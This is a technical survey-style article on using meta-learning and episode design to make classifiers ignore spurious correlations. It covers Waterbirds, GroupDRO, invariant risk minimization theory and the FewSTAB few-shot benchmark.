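# Meta-learning for invariance to spurious correlations across training tasks

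## Spurious correlations and episodic meta-training

Meta-learning for invariance to spurious correlations is a family of methods for training classifiers to ignore misleading cues. A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Researchers call such a feature a spurious feature or a shortcut. A core feature is one whose link to the label holds wherever the classifier has to work. In photographs of cows, grass is a shortcut because most training pictures show cows in pastures, and a classifier that relies on grass misclassifies a cow at the beach. In text, a widely used dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another has words such as "never" and "nobody" in so many of its contradictions that a model can do well just by detecting them.

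Meta-learning trains a model on a long series of small tasks instead of one large dataset. Each task has one set of labelled examples to learn from and another set to test what the model learned. Whoever builds the tasks decides what the two sets have in common, which makes the technique interesting as a remedy for shortcuts.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on shortcuts uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.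 The bird's appearance is the core feature, and the background is the shortcut.

A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports the counts for the 4,795 training images: the majority groups have 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the minority groups, which break the correlation, have 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that it contains 642 waterbirds on land. A few dozen would be too few to measure accuracy on that group with confidence.

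### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. Every image has equal weight, so the 240 minority images make up 5% of the terms in the sum. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 images (95.0%) correctly but gets every minority image wrong.

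This can't be the whole explanation, because a modern network does not stop at 95%. It can fit all 4,795 images, including the 240 whose background doesn't match the bird, and it could do that by using the bird. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, attribute the preference for the background to memorization. A network with more than enough weights can use a feature that works for most images and memorize the exceptions. Using the background leaves 240 exceptions, while using the bird leaves whichever birds are hard to tell apart by looks, and there may well be more of those. Training tends toward the solution with less to memorize. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, large models did badly on the minority, and the harm of extra size went away when the researchers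 replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal. These experiments gave minority examples extra weight in the loss, which ERM does not do. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was poor at every model size.

How quickly a network learns each feature also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network on artificial data. The label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input agrees with the label on a majority of examples. They proved that gradient descent learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute very little gradient, and the weights that would have encoded the real rule stay small. The network ends up nearly perfect on the majority and nearly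 always wrong on the minority, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut. But the proof requires the minority share to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows, whereas the share in Waterbirds is fixed at 5%. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves the same early ordering in a different simplified model of training, again only for shortcuts that are strong and frequent enough.

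Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a classifier as a way of compressing the labels. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $D(p)$ excess bits for each of the $N$ training labels, so its total cost is $L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$. "Is there water in the picture?" is a short rule with some errors. A rule about bills, feet and plumage is long and makes fewer. It becomes the cheaper of the two only when

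$$N>\frac{L_{\text{bird}}-L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}}-D_{\text{bird}}}$$

and with less data than that the background wins. Networks that they trained on a variant of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, switched features in the order this calculation predicts. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence. With still more data a learner may move past the core feature to complicated cues that are peculiar to the training sources, so collecting more images of the same kind is not a dependable cure.

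None of this work exactly describes how a full-sized image network learns Waterbirds, but all of it attributes reliance on the shortcut to the same two conditions. The shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, and the minority group is so small that errors on it add little to the training loss.

### Worst-group accuracy and GroupDRO

Average accuracy hides the failure. Take two imaginary classifiers, with invented accuracies on test images from each group:

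| Group | Training images | Share | Classifier A (invented) | Classifier B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 94% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 70% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% | 88% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% | 92% |
| Average, weighted by share | | | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Worst group | | | 40% | 88% |

Classifier A is three points better on average but gets most waterbirds on land wrong. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, which Parast, Islam and colleagues write as $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ in *HSFM* (2026). Real networks show the same pattern. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM in the 2019 paper averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group.

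Worst-group accuracy is useful because nobody knows in advance which mixture of groups a classifier will meet. Average accuracy depends on that mixture, so classifier A's average drops from 96.3% to 80.7% when the groups are weighted by their shares of the Waterbirds test set instead of the training set. The 2019 paper weights by training shares, which gives a classifier of this sort a higher score. No such average can fall below worst-group accuracy, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* points out, provided that the kind of images within each group stays the same. But the measure covers only the shortcut that defines the groups, so a classifier could score well on all four groups and still depend on an unlabeled cue.

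Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, trains for the worst group directly. It replaces ERM's average over all examples with the average loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst, where $n_g$ is the size of the group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and trains on the weighted examples. A large network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so there is little worst-group loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to use a strong penalty on large network weights or stop training early before GroupDRO reliably helped. GroupDRO also needs a group label for every training image, so someone must identify the shortcut and annotate it beforehand.

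### Three other datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. Its 162,770 training images show 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, and 71,629 women and 66,874 men with other hair. Women appear in 94% of the images of blond people but in only about half of the rest.

Dominoes is a synthetic dataset. Parast and colleagues describe each image as a photograph of a car or truck above a handwritten 0 or 1. The vehicle is the label and the digit is the shortcut.

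CivilComments is a text dataset in which a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, has about 450,000 comments and sixteen groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The training set has 269,038 comments, according to *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023).

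### Episodes

GroupDRO changes the loss and leaves the data as they are, whereas meta-learning uses episodes as its training examples. Each episode is a small task with a support set and a query set (called the meta-test set in some papers). The learner adapts to the labelled examples in the support set, then predicts labels for the query set, and only these predictions contribute to the loss. Meta-training repeats this over many episodes, using the test error on each task as the training error, and adjusts the learner so that what it learns from the support set works on the query set.

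*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) draws episodes in the usual way. It picks some classes at random, then a few examples of each for the support set, and takes the query examples from those that remain. The goal was to recognize new classes from one or five images each, and the paper did not address shortcuts. Because support and query examples come from the same pool, a shortcut that helps on one set will usually help on the other.

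A small episode of bird images can show how the main kinds of learner work. The support set has two images labeled "waterbird", a gull on the ocean and a mallard on a lake, and two labeled "landbird", a wren and a woodpecker, each in a forest. The query is a gull in a bamboo forest. Suppose a network turns each image into two numbers. The first is $+a$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-a$ if it looks like a landbird. The second is $+b$ if the background is water and $-b$ if it is land. The sizes of $a$ and $b$ are the weights the network puts on the core feature (the bird) and the shortcut (the background). Both support waterbirds are then at $(a,b)$, both landbirds at $(-a,-b)$, and the query gull at $(a,-b)$.

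A prototype classifier, the kind that Snell and colleagues introduced, averages the support examples of each class and assigns a query to the nearest average:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\phi(x_i),\qquad p(y=k\mid x)\propto \exp\!\big(-\|f_\phi(x)-c_k\|^2\big)$$

$S_k$ is the set of support examples of class $k$, $f_\phi$ is the network that turns images into vectors, and $c_k$ is the average of the vectors for $S_k$, called the prototype. In the bird episode, the prototypes are $(a,b)$ for waterbirds and $(-a,-b)$ for landbirds. The squared distance from the query gull is $4b^2$ to the waterbird prototype and $4a^2$ to the landbird prototype. The classifier gets the gull right if $a$ is larger than $b$, and otherwise labels it a landbird.

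Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, adapts by gradient steps instead. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train the starting weights $\theta$ of a network so that one or a few steps on a support set lead to good predictions on the query set:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta')$$

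The inner step, of size $\alpha$, produces temporary weights $\theta'$ for this episode. The outer step, of size $\beta$, changes the starting weights, and its gradient passes back through the inner step. In the bird example, we can simplify by letting the inner step change only a final linear layer that starts at zero. With the usual logistic loss, one step on the four support images moves that layer to $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(a,b)$. Its score for the query gull is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(a^2-b^2)$, where a positive score means "waterbird". So the model again classifies the gull correctly only if $a$ exceeds $b$.

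An in-context learner needs neither the averaging nor the gradient step. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that takes the support set, called the context, as part of its input and learns the new task without changing its weights. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) arranges the input as a sequence $(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x_{k+1})$, and the transformer outputs a label for the last item. In the bird episode, the sequence is four images, each followed by its label, and then the gull in the bamboo. The transformer learns how to use the four examples during meta-training. If it learned to compare images mostly by background, it would copy "landbird" from the forest pictures. If "waterbird" and "landbird" mean the same thing in every episode, the transformer may also ignore the context and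 store that one task in its weights, which is known as in-weights learning.

### A shortcut that fails inside the episode

In the prototype example, a network with $a=1$ and $b=2$ relies more on the background, and one with $a=2$ and $b=1$ relies more on the bird. If the query is a gull on the ocean, both networks have the same loss, $\log(1+e^{-4(a^2+b^2)})$, which is practically zero, so training on such queries favours neither. If the gull is in the bamboo forest, the loss is $\log(1+e^{4(b^2-a^2)})$, which is about 12 for the network that relies more on the background and near zero for the other. Random draws from the Waterbirds training set produce a query that separates the networks in this way only about one time in twenty. The same rarity lets ERM rely on the background.

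Episodes can be designed rather than drawn at random. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, survey methods whose episodes imitate a change of data source between learning and testing, and they warn that too little variety among the tasks can leave a model unable to handle new sources. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, apply the idea to shortcuts by giving the support and query sets different spurious correlations, so that a classifier relying heavily on the correlation in the support set does badly on the query set. The loss then penalizes the shortcut in every episode, and over many episodes gradient descent should shrink $b$ relative to $a$. In the bird example, the loss penalizes only reliance on the background, and someone had to know about the background to pick a gull in a forest.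 Experiments are needed to test whether a learner trained this way also gives up shortcuts that none of its episodes contained.

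## How the split between support and query examples decides what is ignored

Changing the shortcut from one task to the next may not stop a meta-learner from using it. Suppose water goes with waterbirds in half of the tasks and with landbirds in the other half. The background then doesn't predict the label over meta-training as a whole, so a single fixed classifier would have to use the bird itself. But a meta-learner can infer from the support set how the background relates to the label in each task, and then rely on the background to classify the query examples. Whether this works depends on how the query set differs from the support set.

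### Three ways to build the query set

Suppose every task has a binary label, with both values equally common, and two binary features. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut matches either the label or its opposite 95% of the time, and a coin toss at the start of each task sets this direction. The two features' errors are independent. A few support examples are enough to find the shortcut's direction. A majority vote over five of them is wrong in about one in 900 tasks, which is rare enough to leave out of the calculation.

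It is worth working out what the best possible learner would do, because meta-training pushes toward it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) restates a 2019 result by Ortega and colleagues that a fully meta-trained model behaves like the Bayes-optimal predictor for its distribution of tasks. For a support set $S$ and a query $x$, that means

$$p(y\mid x,S)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid S)\,p(y\mid x,\tau)$$

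The learner weights each possible task $\tau$ by its probability given the support set, then averages the tasks' predictions. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that this requires a network that can represent this predictor and training that reaches it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), agents trained on small prediction and gambling tasks converged to it. A large network trained on images may not fully converge, so the figures below describe the predictor that training moves a network toward, rather than what any particular network learns.

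| Query design | Best rule | Accuracy in meta-training | Accuracy if the shortcut becomes uninformative | Accuracy if the direction persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the direction persists | Follow the shortcut | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| B: the shortcut is uninformative | Follow the core feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C: the direction always reverses | Invert the shortcut | 95% | 50% | 5% |

In design A, the odds of being correct are 19 to 1 for the shortcut's answer and 9 to 1 for the core feature's. When the two disagree, the shortcut is right about twice as often as the core feature, so the best learner always follows the shortcut. The only effect of choosing the shortcut's direction by coin toss in each task is that the learner must now consult the support set to find that direction.

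In design B, the shortcut matches the label in half of the queries, regardless of how the two were related in the support set. The learner's training accuracy is five points lower than in design A, but its accuracy no longer depends on whether the shortcut matches the label. Harutyunyan and colleagues train their transformers on balanced queries of this kind.

Design C rewards a learner for reversing the shortcut rather than ignoring it, even though it looks like the strictest of the three designs. A learner that follows the support set's shortcut is wrong 95% of the time, so the best learner infers the shortcut's direction from the support set, predicts the opposite, and is right 95% of the time. If the shortcut later keeps the same direction in the support and query examples, that learner's accuracy falls to 5%. The simple prototype and one-step learners of the previous section can't learn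 this reversal because the background enters their scores only through $b^2$, which can't be negative, but a transformer doesn't have this restriction.

### How often the shortcut has to fail

Between these extremes, let the shortcut keep its direction with probability $p$ for each query and reverse it otherwise. A learner that follows the support set's direction is then right with probability

$$0.95p+0.05(1-p)=0.05+0.9p$$

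The core feature is right with probability 0.9, so it wins once $0.05+0.9p<0.9$, that is, once $p$ falls below about 0.944. A break in just under 6% of queries is enough to change the best decision. At the other end, the inverted shortcut is right with probability $0.95-0.9p$, which beats the core feature when $p$ is below about 0.056. Anywhere between those two values, the best learner goes with the core feature. (This assumes that it judges each query alone. If the direction breaks for a whole query set at once, a learner that sees all the unlabeled queries together could check whether the two features mostly agree, and work out the new direction from that.)

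A learner can make the right decision and still let the shortcut affect its probabilities. At $p=0.9$ the shortcut is right in 86% of queries. The best learner always gives the core feature's answer, but it assigns that answer a probability of 98% when the shortcut agrees and 59% when it disagrees. On harder images, the shortcut can therefore decide the answer. If a bird is half hidden by reeds and its appearance gives the right answer only 70% of the time, the same learner follows the background, because the background is right 86% of the time. It would stop doing so only if the break rate exceeded 28%. The shortcut has no effect on the probabilities only when $p=0.5$, which amounts to design B.

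*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyzes nearly the same two-feature model for ordinary classifiers. In one case, the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The ERM classifier always predicts the label indicated by the core feature, assigning it a probability of about 97% when the shortcut agrees and 72% when it disagrees. When the shortcut is reversed so that it is wrong 90% of the time, the ERM classifier's squared-error loss rises to 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a classifier that uses only the core feature, although the two make identical decisions.

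A more general argument for balanced queries comes from *Predictive Modeling in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which considers a family of data distributions that differ only in how the shortcut relates to the label. The paper proves that the predictor learned where the shortcut and the label are independent has the best worst-case performance over the family, under two conditions. First, the family must be varied enough that relying on the shortcut hurts performance in at least one distribution. Second, the shortcut must not help predict the label once the predictor has the full input. The two-feature example meets the second condition because the shortcut is one of the inputs.

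Real inputs may not meet this condition. Puli and colleagues give an example with two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the shortcut and one of the label plus the shortcut. Adding them cancels the shortcut, but because one is noisier, the best predictor on balanced data weights them unequally and keeps some of the shortcut. Their method therefore adds a penalty that pushes the network toward representations like the unweighted sum. Balancing the queries alone does not provide this safeguard.

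### Fixed shortcuts and changing ones

So far the shortcut has been the same feature in every task, such as the second column of a table. With balanced queries, a learner can permanently ignore that column without using the support set to detect that it is unreliable. But it learns nothing that would help if the shortcut were in the third column.

This seems to be what happened when Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a transformer on episodes built from Waterbirds alone. They then asked it to classify the background instead of the bird, using support sets in which the two were unrelated. It was right 58.5% of the time, not much better than guessing, because it had become nearly unable to use the background.

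A learner that must handle new shortcuts needs training episodes in which different features serve as the shortcut. For example, each task could assign the core feature to either of the two columns with equal probability and the shortcut to the other, while keeping the queries balanced. The learner must then work out from the support set which column to trust, but its only evidence is that one column matches the label 95% of the time and the other 90%.

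The best learner for these tasks ignores the more reliable column and predicts from the other. It needs roughly 150 examples to identify the more reliable column 19 times in 20, and with enough examples it reaches 90% accuracy in every training task. This rule does not identify shortcuts in general, although the training accuracy would suggest that it does. If the core feature in a new task matches the label 95% of the time and the shortcut 90%, the learner ignores the core feature and follows the shortcut, so its accuracy falls to 50% once the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

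Suppose the builder removes this giveaway by making both columns match the label 90% of the time in the support set. No learner can then tell which column is the shortcut, so the best strategy is to accept the columns' answer when they agree and guess when they don't. This gives 70% accuracy on balanced queries. The other 20 points came entirely from a regularity in how the builder had planted the shortcuts.

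Restoring the shortcut's random direction can give the learner another clue to which column is the shortcut. If the shortcut runs against the label in half of the tasks and the core feature never does, the learner can identify the shortcut in those tasks from a few examples. Most artificial methods of planting shortcuts probably leave some clue of this kind. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), for instance, plants columns that follow the label closely in the support set and then weaken or flip in the queries. A learner might therefore learn to treat an unusually close match with the label as a sign of a shortcut. That could help on some real tables but hurt on those where the closest match is a real predictor. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that a learner they trained on many synthetic tasks had specialized in the way they planted the shortcuts, since it failed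 on a strong shortcut that they added by a different method.

### What a single support set cannot reveal

The problem with the interchangeable columns also arises in other examples. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe two binary features that match the label 75% and 85% of the time. The first feature could be core and the second a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. Equally, the second could be core and the first a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives exactly the same distribution in both cases. Lin and colleagues also prove that for any pooled distribution of this general kind, some other process with different core features would have produced the same data.

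Methods that seem to find core features without environment labels must therefore rely on an assumption. EIIL, for example, uses the predictions of an ordinarily trained model to guess which examples belong to which environment, which works if that model has mostly learned the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape is core and its color is the shortcut, and on a variant with these roles swapped. On test images with the shortcut reversed, EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% on the original and 17.8% on the variant, compared with 66.4% and 84.7% for a method given the true environment labels. EIIL had in effect assumed that the feature the first model relied on most was the shortcut, the same rule the two-column learner learned.

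A support set is pooled data in this sense. During meta-training, the query labels supply a second environment, and comparing the two sets can expose the shortcut. After meta-training, the learner has only the support set, so any information about what shortcuts look like has to come from its training episodes. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that in their own setting, someone generally has to annotate the shortcut when the training data come from one environment.

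Comparing the support and query sets doesn't help when a shortcut holds in both sets of every episode. Suppose every waterbird photograph in the collection carries the same agency's watermark. Every episode then follows design A for the watermark, and using it never hurts the learner's performance. Puli and colleagues point out that a relationship that never changes within the training distribution can't be identified as spurious from that distribution alone. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a linear model with Gaussian noise. In that model, if the link between shortcut and label is identical in all environments, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features.

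### How many environments it takes

The theory of how many environments are enough deals with ordinary classifiers, not meta-learners, but it is relevant to episodes because support and query sets with different correlations act as different environments. Much of it concerns invariant risk minimization (IRM), an objective for finding features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the objective and includes a theorem in which the required number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation, though two were often enough in its experiments.

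*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which the core features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ shortcut dimensions relate to it differently in each of $E$ environments. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features and each environment provides unlimited data, the best solution under IRM uses only the core features if and only if $E>d_e$.

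Suppose two shortcuts, background and lighting, have average strengths as predictors of 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with the same noise in both. Each shortcut alone is plainly unstable, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments. The sum therefore looks like a core feature, and a classifier that includes it does better on the training data than one that doesn't. In a third environment with strengths 1 and 1, the sum's strength drops to 2, and no other combination of the two shortcuts is stable across all three environments. With a hundred shortcut dimensions, ruling out every combination would take 101 environments.

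The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on almost all of the training data but switches to the shortcuts for inputs far from that data. IRM's penalty for this predictor is tiny, yet on sufficiently different environments it behaves like ERM. Only training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments would rule it out, and with that much coverage ERM should do about as well as IRM. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a predictor, but because one exists, a near-perfect score on IRM's objective is little guarantee that a predictor will ignore the shortcuts in new environments.

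Later work found that the number of training environments needed depends heavily on the assumptions. In the two-feature model of Kamath and colleagues, any two different environments determine which predictors are truly invariant. More generally, they show that almost any two suffice when there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary analytically, which is a strong form of smoothness. If the variation is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. They also found that the simplified, linear form of IRM, which can be computed in practice, accepts predictors that the full form would reject. In the 80% and 75% case above, it picks one with a loss of 0.38 under the reversed shortcut, worse than ERM's 0.28. Adding similar environments would not change that choice.

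*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of environments needed from $d_e$ to roughly $\log d_e$, assuming that the spread of the shortcut features also varies randomly between environments. In each round, its algorithm takes a small fresh batch of environments and keeps only the combinations of features whose spread, given the label, matches across the batch. A combination that matches by chance in one batch is unlikely to match in the next. On the same data, ERM and IRM still need a number of environments proportional to $d_e$. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses the labels to reduce the number instead. With $k$ classes, its method needs about $d_e/k+1$ environments, so for $d_e = 100$, having ten classes would reduce the number from 101 to 11.

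These counts are of little use without knowing how the environments differ. In two-feature simulations in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments leave two candidate sets of stable features, and a suitable third environment leaves only one. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that the environments must disturb every feature that is a consequence of the label, or such a feature will pass as stable. They must also vary the label's direct causes, or a set that omits one will pass. Even when both conditions hold, several sets remain stable, because a harmless feature can be added to the direct causes without making the set unstable. The direct causes are the smallest of these sets. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that shortcuts not exactly compensate for a missing core feature.

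Zhou and colleagues put a number on diversity. Let $\gamma$ measure how much the shortcuts' behavior differs between environments, $k$ the number of core dimensions and $d$ the number of dimensions in all. Provided that the differences reach every shortcut direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Halving the differences means four times as much data, or four times as many environments. On synthetic data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 took the share of correctly identified core features from 20% to 100%. Their results on real photographs are harder to read. "High diversity" on Waterbirds meant removing the bias that the environments had shared, and plain ERM's worst-group accuracy went from 68% to 84% as a result, so much of the improvement may come simply from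 a weaker shortcut.

The proviso about directions matters most for episodes. A thousand episodes with different backgrounds but the same lighting count as a thousand environments for the background, but only one for the lighting.

Even with enough variety, the search for stable features may take too long to carry out. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) notes that general methods for finding these features rely, explicitly or implicitly, on trying every combination of features. The paper constructs cases with as few as two environments in which exhaustive search succeeds on a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, assuming a certain related problem is hard. These are worst cases, and simple structure in the data can make the search easy. Someone who already knows the shortcut can avoid the search,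 because balancing the query examples requires only a label for the shortcut on each training example.

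## What few-shot learners do when training does not vary the shortcuts

Researchers usually train few-shot learners, which are meant to learn new classes from a handful of examples, on random episodes. These episodes follow design A from the previous section, which rewards a learner for using the support set's shortcuts. Only experiments can show how heavily real networks come to rely on these shortcuts. The usual experiment tests a trained learner on new episodes in which a shortcut from the support set fails on the queries.

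### FewSTAB: test episodes built from captions

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, who also developed the training method SPUME, describe such a test, called FewSTAB, in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024). It reuses existing photographs, and nobody has to label the shortcuts by hand. A vision-language model captions every test image, and a second program extracts the nouns and adjectives as the image's attributes. A caption about a green vase on a wooden table yields "green", "vase", "wooden" and "table". An attribute counts as spurious for a class if it appears in some but not all of the class's images.

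The procedure for building an episode has four steps:

1. Draw five classes at random and assign each one a spurious attribute, such as "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls.
2. Fill the support set with images that have their own class's attribute and none of the other four. All the support vases are blue and all the bowls are green.
3. For the query set, look for images that lack their own class's attribute but have one assigned to another class, such as green vases.
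4. Among these, take the images with the fewest other common attributes, so that a learner can't get by on some unplanned shortcut.

If step 3 finds too few images, the procedure accepts images that merely lack their own class's attribute.

A learner that classifies by color will call the green vase a bowl. This test uses design C, which is reasonable as long as the learner has not learned to invert the shortcut by training on such queries.

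Zheng and colleagues report worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the five classes the learner handles worst in each episode, averaged over 3,000 episodes. Taking the minimum makes the scores look low. With 15 queries per class, random guessing would score about 9%, compared with 20% if accuracy were averaged across the classes.

They tested ten methods, all using the same fairly small image network. Three adapt by gradient steps, as MAML does, and five mostly work by comparing images, as the prototype classifier (ProtoNet) does. All eight trained on random episodes. The other two, Baseline++ and RFS, instead train an ordinary classifier on all the training classes and then fit a new final layer to each support set. Two of the datasets, miniImageNet and the larger tieredImageNet, contain everyday objects and animals. CUB-200 contains bird photographs and supplied the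 birds for Waterbirds. In every dataset, the test classes are absent from training.

The table gives worst-class accuracy in percent with five support images per class, first on random episodes and then on FewSTAB episodes.

| Method | Type | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | Gradient steps | 25.4 → 14.8 | 30.6 → 13.7 | 45.5 → 31.6 |
| LEO | Gradient steps | 41.3 → 26.3 | 57.2 → 29.5 | 59.8 → 46.6 |
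| BOIL | Gradient steps | 15.2 → 13.1 | 18.6 → 14.9 | 21.3 → 19.2 |
| ProtoNet | Comparison | 52.0 → 32.1 | 62.5 → 31.0 | 75.7 → 60.1 |
| DN4 | Comparison | 42.7 → 27.6 | 40.6 → 16.1 | 73.6 → 59.3 |
| R2D2 | Comparison | 50.8 → 35.4 | 61.1 → 31.1 | 75.2 → 58.7 |
| CAN | Comparison | 54.2 → 36.4 | 64.2 → 31.2 | 61.6 → 41.3 |
| RENet | Comparison | 56.5 → 36.2 | 63.5 → 30.3 | 71.8 → 52.9 |
| Baseline++ | No episodes | 44.9 → 29.5 | 59.1 → 30.0 | 29.8 → 16.9 |
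| RFS | No episodes | 55.7 → 36.9 | 62.7 → 31.2 | 74.3 → 55.0 |
| Average loss | | 15.1 | 26.1 | 14.7 |

Every method lost accuracy on every dataset. BOIL lost the least, but only because its worst-class accuracy was already close to chance. Training on random episodes doesn't seem to have made the problem better or worse than ordinary training would. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet, which trains on episodes, lost 19.9 points, and RFS, which uses ordinary training, lost 18.8.

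The most striking results are on tieredImageNet, where seven methods scored between 57% and 64% on random episodes but between 29.5% and 31.2% on FewSTAB episodes. The advantages some methods had on random episodes almost disappeared once the attributes were misleading. On CUB-200, by contrast, the methods with the best ordinary accuracy mostly stayed ahead, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the dataset having few spurious attributes.

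### How much of the loss comes from shortcuts

A vase without any of the usual attributes of vase pictures may be hard to recognize, so the whole loss can't be attributed to shortcuts. In a variant that helps separate the two explanations, Zheng and colleagues selected the queries as before but drew the support images at random, which removes the planted correlation. The average loss on miniImageNet fell from 15.1 points to 6.7, so roughly 8 of the 15 points depend on the planted correlation. The same subtraction gives about 10 of the 26 points on tieredImageNet and 7 of the 15 on CUB-200. Harder pictures could explain the rest, as could the correlations that random support sets still contain.

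Another variant changed the query images. When they simply lacked their own class's attribute, the average loss on miniImageNet was 5.1 points. Adding an attribute from another class raised the loss to 13.3 points, and the filter in step 4 raised it to 15.1. Cues that point to a wrong class cause most of the loss, and missing cues cause much less.

With one support image per class instead of five, the average drop in accuracy on miniImageNet was only about 7 points. Part of the reason is that one-image scores are closer to chance and have less room to fall. But five pictures of blue vases also reveal a correlation between blue and vases that a single picture can't. Averaging the five into a prototype weakens the features that vary between them and keeps the ones they share, including the blue. The extra images raised accuracy on both kinds of episode, but more on the random ones.

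The captions are rough. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with a second captioning model, BLIP, and on miniImageNet each model found only about a third of the other's attributes. On CUB-200, some of BLIP's attributes were words for birds or their parts, which are core features. Yet the ranking of the ten methods hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of any loss.

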